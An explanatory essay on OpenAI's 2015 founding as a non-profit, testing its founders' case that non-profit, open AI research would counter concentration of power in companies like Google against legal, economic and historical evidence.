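# Non-profit and open AI research as a check on corporate concentration: OpenAI's founding model and its alternatives

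## What non-profit, open and concentrated mean

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders, among them Elon Musk and Sam Altman, intended to publish its work and to keep a few companies from controlling advanced AI. The laboratory soon needed far more money than donors gave, so it took on investors in 2019. Since October 2025, its business has been a company with shareholders, controlled by a charity called the OpenAI Foundation.

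OpenAI's founders expected a non-profit to behave differently from a company, publication to spread power, and one more strong laboratory to weaken the hold of the largest. Any of these ideas could be true while the others are false, but people tend to conflate them, so the terms need to be kept distinct.

### What a non-profit may do with its money

A non-profit, despite its name, may charge for its services and take in more than it spends, but it may not pay the difference to the people who run it. Suppose a charity runs a museum that takes in $12 million a year from tickets, gifts and a café, and spends $11 million. It can save the remaining million or put it into a new wing, and it can pay its director a reasonable salary. It cannot divide the million among its trustees or give it to the family that founded the museum.

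*Inurement/private benefit*, an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) page for charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, states that none of a charity's net earnings may go to a private person with an interest in its activities. A longer IRS technical guide also covers benefits to outsiders who are not a proper object of charity. Legal scholars call the ban on distributing earnings the non-distribution constraint, and economists have argued that it gives donors and customers a reason to trust an organisation. But the rule does not by itself oblige a charity to publish what it learns or to let anyone outside the board have a say.

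A charity can also own a business. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, the law professors Eldar and Ørberg (2026) give the examples of Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex, which non-profit foundations control. They find two reasons for this control. Some non-profits want the income, which they spend on charitable work, while the company pursues profit much as its competitors do. Others want to steer what the company does, because its social purpose might lose out if investors were in charge. OpenAI before October 2025 is one of their main examples of the second kind, and they think the change that month moved it towards the first. Under American law, a private foundation, which usually has one donor or a handful, faces a tax of up to 200% if it keeps more than 20% of a business for too long, but most other charities face few limits.

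Under the Delaware Code's subchapter on public benefit corporations (PBCs), a PBC is a for-profit company that can pay dividends like any other. Its founding certificate must name at least one public benefit, and its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and can consider other people's interests only so far as this ultimately benefits the stockholders.

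It is doubtful how much the balancing duty achieves. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve. The people the public benefit is meant to help have no claim on the directors. Only stockholders can sue, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its own rules require it. The form therefore lets directors put profit second but puts little pressure on them to do so. That pressure has to come from a large stockholder who cares about the benefit, a role a controlling charity could play.

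### Four things people call open

A laboratory that calls its work open may publish its papers, code or model weights, or it may only let people use a finished product for free.

A paper describes an idea and the experiments behind it. A competent reader can learn from it, but to use the result she has to rebuild it, which for a large model takes a great deal of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). Code means the long programs that prepare the data and train the model, and the much shorter ones that run it afterwards. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model itself, can alter it, and can keep it even if the developer later regrets releasing it. A ChatGPT user has only access to a finished product, and the developer can change its price, rules or underlying model at any time.

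Having a model's weights, rather than only being able to use it, matters a good deal to scientists. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text through a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and filters. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, a full account of its design, and enough code to calculate the probability it assigns to every possible next piece of text. A researcher with the weights can study a fixed model, but with a closed model she can't be sure which part of the hidden procedure produced an answer or whether the same procedure will be in use next month.

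OpenAI's own releases show that a lab can provide some of these things without the others. In February 2019, while still purely a non-profit, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers) trained on 8 million web pages. With *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake or abusive text. It also offered the public no product built on the model. In May, OpenAI released a somewhat larger version with 345 million parameters and shared the two largest versions with chosen partners in AI and security. None of the four categories describes this selective sharing well.

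Four years later, in 2023, the position was nearly the reverse. Anyone willing to pay could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, the hardware, the amount of compute, how the dataset was built and the training method, citing both competition and safety. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the computing time used to train the larger one, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but describes the training data only briefly, as trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge.

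People disagree about how much of this a developer must release before it can fairly call a model open. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI based on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the complete training code, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but lets them keep the data themselves private. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this last point is still in dispute. Some people regard the data as the real source of a model, since the weights are distilled from them, while others answer that privacy and licensing often rule out a full release.

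Most downloadable models fall short even of the Initiative's standard. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, therefore use "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download, and note that only some of these are open source. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 with its weights and training methods but no training data, is open-weight. A fully open model comes with its weights, data and training code. Non-profits and universities, including the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, have produced several. Smith and colleagues observe that these models get less attention and use than the big companies' models. They call it "open-washing" when developers advertise openness but withhold the parts an outsider would need to check or rebuild the system.

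### Concentration of what?

AI is concentrated when a few organisations hold most of the compute, talent, models or decision-making power, and it matters which of these they hold.

Concentration in compute probably causes the other kinds. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a loop in which access to compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next round of chips and data centres. Researchers join the same companies because they like to work where they can run large experiments. The market for models looks less concentrated than it is, since a customer may have ten to choose from, nearly all running on the same few companies' clouds and chips.

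Concentration of decisions is the hardest kind to see. A company that supplies a widely used model decides through its terms of service what research customers may do with it, what content it will produce, and when an account gets shut off. Marciniak calls this private governance, and thinks it is most dangerous where people need the service, can't easily replace the supplier, can't see how it makes decisions, and have nobody to appeal to. On this account, AI can benefit many people while the decisions and the returns stay with a few. His article is a narrative review, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

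Free distribution may also leave control unchanged. Smith and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, which Facebook developed as a free toolkit for building neural networks. Anyone can use it, but whoever controls it influences the designs and working habits that everyone else adopts by default. A university that downloads an open-weight model may still lack the compute to do much with it.

### Four questions

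These distinctions come down to four questions about any laboratory: who decides, who gets the knowledge, who can use the results, and who gets the money. The table gives the answers for a drug company controlled by a foundation, a private AI company, and OpenAI at the time of GPT-2.

| | Who decides | Who gets the knowledge | Who can use the results | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | A non-profit foundation, through its control of the company | Anyone, in so far as patents publish inventions | Buyers of the medicines; rivals only once a patent expires | The foundation, for its charitable work, and outside shareholders |
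| DeepSeek, with R1 | The company | Anyone, for the methods and weights; nobody outside, for the data | Anyone with strong enough hardware | The company's owners |
| OpenAI, with GPT-2 in February 2019 | The non-profit | Anyone, for the paper; nobody outside, for the dataset and training code | Anyone, for the small version only | Nobody, as there was no product to sell |

The charity-controlled company uses patents to keep competitors away from its product, and the private company gives its model away. Legal form largely determines who gets the money and affects who makes the decisions, but it is a poor guide to how open the work is or how concentrated the field is.

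### The field in 2014 and 2015

When OpenAI's founders were making their plans, the worry about concentration was mostly about talent, and about Google in particular. In January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, a London start-up, for an undisclosed price that reports put at $400 million to $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). DeepMind had no product, but in December 2013 it had released a paper on software that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen alone and beat an expert human at three of them.

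Expertise was also concentrated. In *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (MIT Technology Review, 2014), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, and the basis of nearly all current AI), estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in the subject and that DeepMind employed about a dozen of them. If he was right, Google gained roughly a quarter of the world's experts by buying DeepMind. That fraction is uncertain, because it rests on one man's estimate and many of the 50 were still graduate students. Google had also hired Geoffrey Hinton and several of his students the year before, and Facebook had hired Yann LeCun. Of the three men usually credited with founding deep learning, only Bengio was still a full-time academic.

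Money helped draw AI researchers to companies. The head of Microsoft's research arm compared the pay of deep-learning experts to that of first-year professional quarterbacks. Offers have since gone far higher, with Meta reportedly offering one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security. Computing power also mattered. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had won Hinton over with the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's.

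Universities lost AI researchers to technology companies. In 2015 Uber hired 40 of the 140 staff of a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, as The Economist reported in *Million-dollar babies* (2016). Technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals that year, four times as much as in 2010. There was no reliable count of the academics who left, though Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* mentions estimates that most professors with deep-learning expertise had gone to industry. But companies had also begun to give Bengio grants, and he planned to increase his number of graduate students from four to 15.

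The companies still let their researchers publish and released some of their software for free, while keeping many of the profitable findings to themselves. Knowledge was so far much less concentrated than talent or compute, but The Economist recorded a fear that Google might eventually hold something close to an intellectual monopoly.

Musk put it more strongly in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). He had a case to win and was exaggerating, since Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Baidu were all bidding for the same few people. But researchers who wanted that much computing power had almost nowhere to go outside these companies. In December 2015, Musk and several other technology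 executives pledged more than $1 billion to a non-profit laboratory that would make its research public.

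## The case OpenAI's founders made in 2015

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher who had left Google to direct its research, announced the laboratory in a short statement on 11 December 2015. Its goal was to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The statement gives few reasons. Most of the founders' reasoning is in emails they sent each other in 2015 and early 2016, which became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by the journalist Hayden Field, summarises many of them.

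The founders never set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Somebody will build human-level AI, whatever anyone does to prevent it.
2. It matters who builds it, and a profit-seeking company such as Google is a bad candidate.
3. A body without financial obligations can aim at everyone's good.
4. Such a body can still recruit top researchers.
5. AI spread among many people is safer than AI held by a few.

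If all five are true, it makes sense to set up a well-funded non-profit laboratory, hire the best people and give the results away. The emails name a rival company and include the claim that nobody could stop human-level AI. Brockman and Sutskever included neither in the public statement, though they treated human-level AI as a matter of when.

### Somebody will build it, and preferably not Google

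On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the 50 or so best researchers. The technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file.

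The case for a new laboratory depended on that "almost definitely not". If people could stop AI, or slow it considerably, starting another laboratory to build it would be an odd response to its dangers. Altman gave no argument for the claim in his email. He still saw a role for governments and promised to support regulation. By June he was planning a public letter about it, which he wanted to hold back until the laboratory was under way.

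Sceptics in the press mostly disputed a different claim, that human-level AI was close or frightening. *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015), whose reporter had spent the week at the field's main conference in Montreal, said it would take much more than deep learning "to achieve even toddler-like levels of intelligence". A columnist in Fortune (2015) wasn't afraid of intelligent machines because he thought history showed that humans end up harnessing technology, not the reverse. Neither writer denied that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, and AI has since improved much faster than the toddler comparison implied.

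A better objection is that people who believe AI is unstoppable help to make it so, because each laboratory that joins on the grounds that others will go ahead anyway gives the others a reason to hurry. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) came close to this point in *Should AI Be Open?*, six days after OpenAI's launch. He had heard from people in the field that the competition was heating up, and he feared that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who no longer expected anyone to be careful.

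The case against Google had two parts, which the founders tended not to separate. Stacey Higginbotham (2015) put the part about profit most clearly on launch day, writing in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu often shared their research papers, but commercial interests determined what they worked on.

The other part of the case was about particular people. Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI would not have existed if Larry Page, Google's co-founder, hadn't called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life-forms, according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. Fortune (2026) also reports that he traced the whole story to that insult. This is a litigant's memory of a private quarrel more than ten years earlier, and Altman's email of May 2015 doesn't mention Page. Musk's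 fear of DeepMind, by then part of Google, is easier to confirm because he wrote about it at the time. In November 2015 he proposed calling the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The following February he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

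Musk gave his fullest statement of purpose in April 2016, when the *New York Times* asked him to reply to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk wrote that a powerful technology can do harm as well as good, so it was wise to make sure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

A non-profit has no shareholders to enrich, which addresses the complaint about profit but not the complaint about who is in charge. Page's reported remarks had nothing to do with money, and a charity run by one person with the same opinions would worry Musk just as much. To address that concern, the founders would have had to divide control of the charity itself.

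Alexander was not much worried about a dominant company. He pointed out that people had once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. If a company did become too powerful, he argued, the government could break it up or regulate it. He recognised that this argument holds only if AI improves slowly enough for governments to react. If it improved faster, he thought, publishing the research would be even more dangerous.

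### Free of financial obligations

The founders believed that a laboratory with no need to make money could, in the words of the announcement, "better focus on a positive human impact". Altman's draft used the phrase "maximal positive human impact". Musk was more tentative in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy at the launch. Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reports his conclusion, after talking to Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and others, that it would "probably be a good thing" to set up a non-profit "with no obligation to maximize profitability".

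Only a modest version of the premise is defensible. A lab with no duty to shareholders has one less reason to neglect the public, but it still has to work out what the public good is.

Higginbotham was glad that OpenAI existed but complained that she saw nobody in it from outside the "tech bubble". She wanted it to include people from Washington and activists from communities that biased software had already treated unfairly. On the same day in London, the new Foundation for Responsible Robotics was inviting lawyers, activists and philosophers to join. OpenAI's named donors, by contrast, were six technology entrepreneurs and investors, Y Combinator's research arm, the Indian IT company Infosys and Amazon's cloud computing business.

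Musk had doubts about the legal form. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, he told Altman that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. He objected specifically to Altman's plan to give the researchers a salary from the non-profit and shares in Y Combinator, which he thought "muddies the alignment of incentives". In another email that month, however, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a plain charity. It would eventually try to bring in more than it spent and put the surplus into its reserves, which is how the non-distribution constraint works in practice. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his preference for a standard company.

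OpenAI and Musk later each quoted the part of the record that suited them. OpenAI (2024) published the 20 November email as evidence that Musk had questioned the non-profit from the start, while conceding that its other founders had thought a non-profit was the right path at the time. OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on such emails at the trial, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). Quartz reported his answer as "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to". The emails support only the weaker conclusion that Musk was still making up his mind in November 2015, and he then put his name and money behind a charity. The jury did not have to decide what the founders had intended because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

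### Recruiting on less money

The founders cared most about hiring that winter because they thought progress depended mainly on talent. "Powerful ideas are produced by top people", Sutskever wrote to Musk in February 2016. He thought massive clusters of computers were worth getting, but wrote that they "play a less important role". If he was right, a laboratory funded by donations could compete with Google with a few dozen exceptional people and only a moderate amount of hardware.

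Musk told Altman on 8 December that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. He wrote in his draft that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version omits that clause, and the founders warn only that "the work is difficult" and hope that the goal and the structure are "what matters most to the best in the field". The size of the pledge served the same purpose. Brockman had been thinking of $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, though he eventually gave about $38 million. The founders announced $1 billion and said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

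Brockman's standard offer letter in November gave a salary of $175,000. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding member's salary and asked each to promise personally to ignore rival offers. In an email to Musk on 21 February 2016, Brockman set out what OpenAI was paying and what he had heard about its competitors.

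| Employer | Whose pay | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Founding team, first offer | $175,000 salary |
| OpenAI | Founding team, after the launch | $275,000 salary, plus a 0.25% stake in Y Combinator |
| OpenAI | New recruits, February 2016 | $175,000 salary and a $125,000 performance bonus, in cash or shares |
| DeepMind | A founding member of OpenAI | $250,000 in total |
| Apple | Researchers it was courting | $550,000 in cash, plus stock |
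| Google | Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Facebook | An engineer OpenAI hoped to hire | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook | A founding member of OpenAI | About $1.25 million, a verbal offer only |

These figures are second-hand, and the largest was never put in writing. OpenAI's own terms were also better than the salaries suggest. Brockman treated a 0.12% stake in Y Combinator as equal to a $125,000 bonus, after discounting it steeply because it couldn't be sold for eight years. By that estimate, the founders' 0.25% was worth about $260,000.

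Altman offered researchers shares in Y Combinator to give them a "significant financial upside" that was "uncorrelated to what they build". With a sliver of several hundred unrelated start-ups, they would hardly gain from rushing out a product, whereas a stake in the laboratory would have rewarded them for it. This was a clever way to compete for staff without giving them a stake in the technology, although it worked only because a friendly investor had shares to spare.

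The evidence partly supports the premise about recruitment. Several people did join for a fraction of what they could have earned, and one of them had turned down DeepMind's money for a salary that was at first lower. But money still mattered to them. The Facebook engineer was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. When Brockman asked whether to hold firm on pay, Musk told him to offer more, because without the best researchers OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". Every raise also increased the amount donors had to provide, so the premise about hiring was in tension with the one about having no financial obligations.

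### Many AIs or a few

In his email of 24 June 2015, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". These aims are in some tension, since the laboratory would have to build the technology before anyone else did and only then share it. In December, Musk drafted an announcement in which OpenAI would spread the technology so that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated". Altman's version was that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

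Levy asked whether OpenAI would also empower "Dr. Evil" by giving everything away. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that similarly "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought a single AI far more powerful than everything else was the worse danger, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor got control of it.

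Brockman gave *Wired* a more careful version of the argument in March 2016. He suggested that many AI agents of roughly equal ability could together restrain a single bad actor, though he wouldn't claim that OpenAI had all the answers. The argument depends on the agents being roughly equal, and publication alone doesn't ensure that, since whoever has the most compute gains the most from a published method. It also assumes that defending is about as easy as attacking. Well-meaning AIs would be little help if a hostile one could do irreversible damage before they noticed.

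Alexander also challenged the premise by asking what happens when some builders are more careful than others. In his example, Dr. Good tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral skips the tests to finish first. Dr. Good can stay ahead if the best researchers join her. But if she publishes each advance as she makes it, Dr. Amoral can download her work and switch on the finished system while she is still testing, so the least careful builder sets the pace for everyone.

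He illustrated this with a story set in the 1920s. A group of wealthy people fear that whichever country controls the uranium supply will rule the world, so they look for a bomb that needs no uranium. They find one that anybody can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a slight mistake in building it destroys half the planet. They post the instructions to every household, which prevents any country from having a monopoly on the bomb, but everyone is dead within a week.

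His argument assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly animal intelligence to far beyond human in a matter of weeks. It also assumes that powerful AI is difficult to control unless its makers have prepared for it in advance. He accepted that if AI improved gradually and remained easy to steer, the main worry would be who controlled it, and OpenAI's model would make the most sense. AI has not so far made such a sudden jump, which counts in the founders' favour. But Dr. Amoral saves time by skipping the tests at any speed of progress, so the point about carelessness does not depend on a hard takeoff. Sutskever partly conceded this in January 2016, when he told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

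The announcement exists in two versions, which differ on this issue. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn 2015) is a copy of the press release posted on the day of the launch on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. In this copy the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review quoted the same words from OpenAI's website the next day. The copy now on OpenAI's site has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and otherwise matches Conn's except in the contact details. Alexander's essay of 17 December 2015 already has the shorter wording, so either he trimmed the quotation or OpenAI changed the text soon after the announcement.

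### Who would hold the keys

The founders planned from the beginning to hold some things back, and somebody would have to decide which. Altman proposed a plan in June 2015, and Musk replied "Agree on all". Under the plan, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Altman thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't be one of the five.

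In October Altman proposed a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He and Musk would start it, and three others might join over the following year. Musk called governance "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. By 20 November Altman was describing an ordinary board of directors, in which he, Musk and Sutskever would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule.

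This plan let very few people decide how to spread a technology. The five proposed governors were all rich American technology entrepreneurs, and nobody outside the group could have outvoted them. The founders could reply that someone has to judge what is too dangerous to publish, and that the whole world can't vote on it. But the main safeguard was still the governors' good intentions, and the founders had refused to accept good intentions as a safeguard at Google.

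The legal documents are vaguer than the emails. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's charity registry, includes the certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015. The certificate commits the charity's property irrevocably to its purposes and writes in the non-distribution constraint. If OpenAI closed down, what was left would go to another charity or to a government. On openness, it states that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves the directors to decide when that is. (Field quotes a different purpose clause from a trial exhibit with the same date, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That phrase is not in the certificate that California received.)

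In the announcement, the founders promised to share any patents with the world and to "strongly" encourage researchers to publish, but they did not promise to give up ownership. According to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the IRS in 2016 that it would regularly release its research and share software under open-source licences, but also that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops". An owner can license its work to everyone for free and still decide not to do so with later work.

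The bylaws in the California filing allow one to seven directors, and only the directors can elect or remove a director. None of the ten articles deals specifically with dangerous technology, though the board's general power over the charity's activities would cover a decision to release such technology. When California received the form in August 2017, OpenAI had three directors: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, who was also its president.

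## The economics of research without profit, and evidence from genetics

The idea that some research goes better without a profit motive is much older than OpenAI, and it rests on two arguments. Economists around 1960 argued that companies spend too little on research because others can use the resulting knowledge without paying for it. In 1980, a legal scholar argued that people can more safely trust a non-profit when they can't check what they are getting. None of these writers was considering laboratories that need enormous amounts of computing power.

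### Why companies do too little basic research

The economist Richard Nelson published his version in 1959. It concerned basic research, which aims at understanding and not at a particular product. Its value lies in the later inventions it makes possible, and nobody can predict what they will be or who will make them. Looking back on the paper in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he still thought this was right and still wanted basic results to be in the public domain. The one mistake he admitted was assuming that companies couldn't patent such results, when in some cases they have.

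Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, made the argument more general by treating research as the production of information. Information costs almost nothing to pass on, so once someone has made a discovery, it is best for everyone to have it for free, but then nobody earns anything from it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. One buyer can also pass copies to the rest, and employees take what they know to their next job.

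Patents help only in part. In Arrow's example, tests show that a certain metal withstands high heat. A patent holder might charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason. But if the result leads another inventor to test chemically related metals, she has also used the discovery, and no patent office could work out what she owes for it. This problem is worst for basic research, since its only use is as an input to further research.

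Suppose a research project costs $20 million and has a one-in-four chance of producing a method worth $200 million in total to its possible users. Its average benefit is $50 million, so it is worth doing. A company that can't stop others from copying the method might collect only $40 million of the $200 million. Its average return would then be $10 million, so it wouldn't fund the project. With a patent it might collect $90 million, for an average return of $22.5 million, which is just enough to cover the cost. But the licence fee would put off some users, and if they would have gained $60 million between them, the method would produce only $140 million of benefit.

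| Who pays, and on what terms | Does the project happen? | Benefit if it succeeds | Average benefit, less the $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company without a patent | No | None | None |
| A company with a patent | Yes | $140 million | $15 million |
| A donor or government, with free publication | Yes | $200 million | $30 million |

The last row flatters donors and governments a little, because it assumes that they choose projects as well as a company would.

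Arrow also compared a dominant company's incentive to invent with a newcomer's. If the dominant company earns $100 million a year from an old product and could earn $130 million from a better one, inventing the better product would bring it only $30 million more a year, while a newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $130 million. He concluded that a monopoly has less reason to innovate, unless it is much better at keeping the value of its inventions to itself. The result depends on his assumption that nobody else can enter the market. A company that expects a rival to invent the better product stands to lose its $100 million, which gives it a strong reason to invent the product first.

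He concluded that research needs money from the government or "some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". That leaves open who should do the research, since a government could pay a company and require it to publish. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) makes the same complaint about the traditional argument, which shows why basic research needs a subsidy but is less clear on why a university should get it instead of a private corporation.

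The underinvestment argument fits only part of what a frontier laboratory does. Companies were already investing in AI in 2014, when Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, which had no product. They could expect to keep much of the value, because a rival that reads a paper about a large model may lack the computers to build one, and a company can charge for every use of a chatbot. In such cases the remaining problem is that knowledge is underused, as when OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. The argument is much stronger for work that every developer could use and nobody can easily sell, such as tests for dangerous abilities or studies of why models fail.

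### Trust where outsiders cannot check

Suppose a donor gives a laboratory $10 million to test AI models for dangerous abilities. A careful job costs $10 million and a careless one costs $6 million, and the donor can't tell them apart. If the laboratory is a company, its owners can do the careless job and keep $4 million. If it is a non-profit, the non-distribution constraint removes that temptation by barring the people who control it from keeping the surplus. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out this reasoning in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) and called the problem contract failure, meaning that an ordinary contract can't protect people who can't judge what they paid for.

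An entrepreneur may even want to accept the ban on distributing profits. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built on Hansmann's definition to explain why anyone would start a non-profit when a company would let her keep the profits. Roughly, giving up the right to pocket any savings makes it believable that she won't cut corners later, which may attract donors, staff and customers who would otherwise have stayed away.

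It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond donors. Hansmann himself wrote in a 1981 reply to a critic that contract failure is much weaker for non-profits funded by selling services than for those funded by gifts. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* is more critical and would limit the idea to donors, on the grounds that non-profits serving customers solve a different problem.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the claim that non-profits are generally more trustworthy, and argues that it is a mistake to compare what a non-profit manager would gain by cheating with what a company's manager would gain. That comparison could mislead because it leaves out what each could lose. Suppose the careless test has a one-in-four chance of being discovered. The company's owner would gain $4 million but might lose $20 million in the value of her shares, an average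 loss of $5 million, so she does the job properly. The charity's director might gain only $200,000 in perks and easier work, but if exposure would cost him no more than $400,000 in future salary, his average loss is at most $100,000, and he cheats. With other numbers the charity would behave better than the company, so legal form alone doesn't determine which is more trustworthy.

Contract failure describes OpenAI in 2015 fairly well. Its donors were paying for a benefit to humanity, which they could not inspect, and some of its researchers accepted lower pay partly because of the purpose. The theory fits ChatGPT less well, because a customer can usually tell whether an answer is useful, though not what the developer does with her conversations or how carefully it tested the model. The theory also does not cover people who are neither donors nor customers, such as the victim of a fraudster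 who uses AI-written messages, because they have no contract with the developer. A non-profit developer has one less reason to ignore the victim's interests, but the victim has no more power over it than over a company.

### The trouble with having no owner

A shareholder with a large stake gains when managers spend money well, so she has a reason to watch them and to replace them if they don't. A charity's donors can do little except stop giving. Arrow saw the same difficulty with publicly funded research, where the government usually paid a contractor its costs plus a fixed fee, whatever the results. His partial answer was that contractors who performed badly would find it harder to get the next contract.

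C. J. Hitch, a RAND Corporation colleague who commented on Arrow's paper, was more worried. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money and the US Army bought the best one. By 1962 a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, which was too much for any company to risk, so the Air Force chose a winner from drawings and paid its costs. Companies promised too much in their drawings, and the winner then faced no competition. Hitch thought better contracts might help, but he could not offer a practical alternative. A donor who can afford only one very expensive laboratory is in a similar position.

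Donors can also steer a non-profit, unless it has an endowment or so many small donors that it can ignore any one of them. OpenAI had a handful of donors, and Musk had promised to cover whatever the others didn't provide, which gave him a good deal of influence over an organization meant to serve everyone.

Insiders at a non-profit can still be motivated by pay and reputation. Reasonable pay at a charity depends on what competitors offer, so OpenAI could raise its founders' salaries right after the launch without coming near the limit. No rule limits the pursuit of reputation, and a scientist at a non-profit may want to be first to build something as badly as one at a company. Altman's own plan in 2015 was to create "the first general AI". The best defence of non-profits is that company managers want fame and good salaries too, so a non-profit at least removes the temptation of profit for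 owners.

The objection I find hardest to answer on a non-profit's behalf would be the one about usefulness.

A company that misjudges what people want loses money and finds out fairly soon, while a non-profit can go on for years producing things nobody needs. A non-profit has to find its own measure of benefit. Companies can use sales, although these are a poor measure because they leave out people who can't pay and people harmed by what others buy.

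### Academic freedom against private focus

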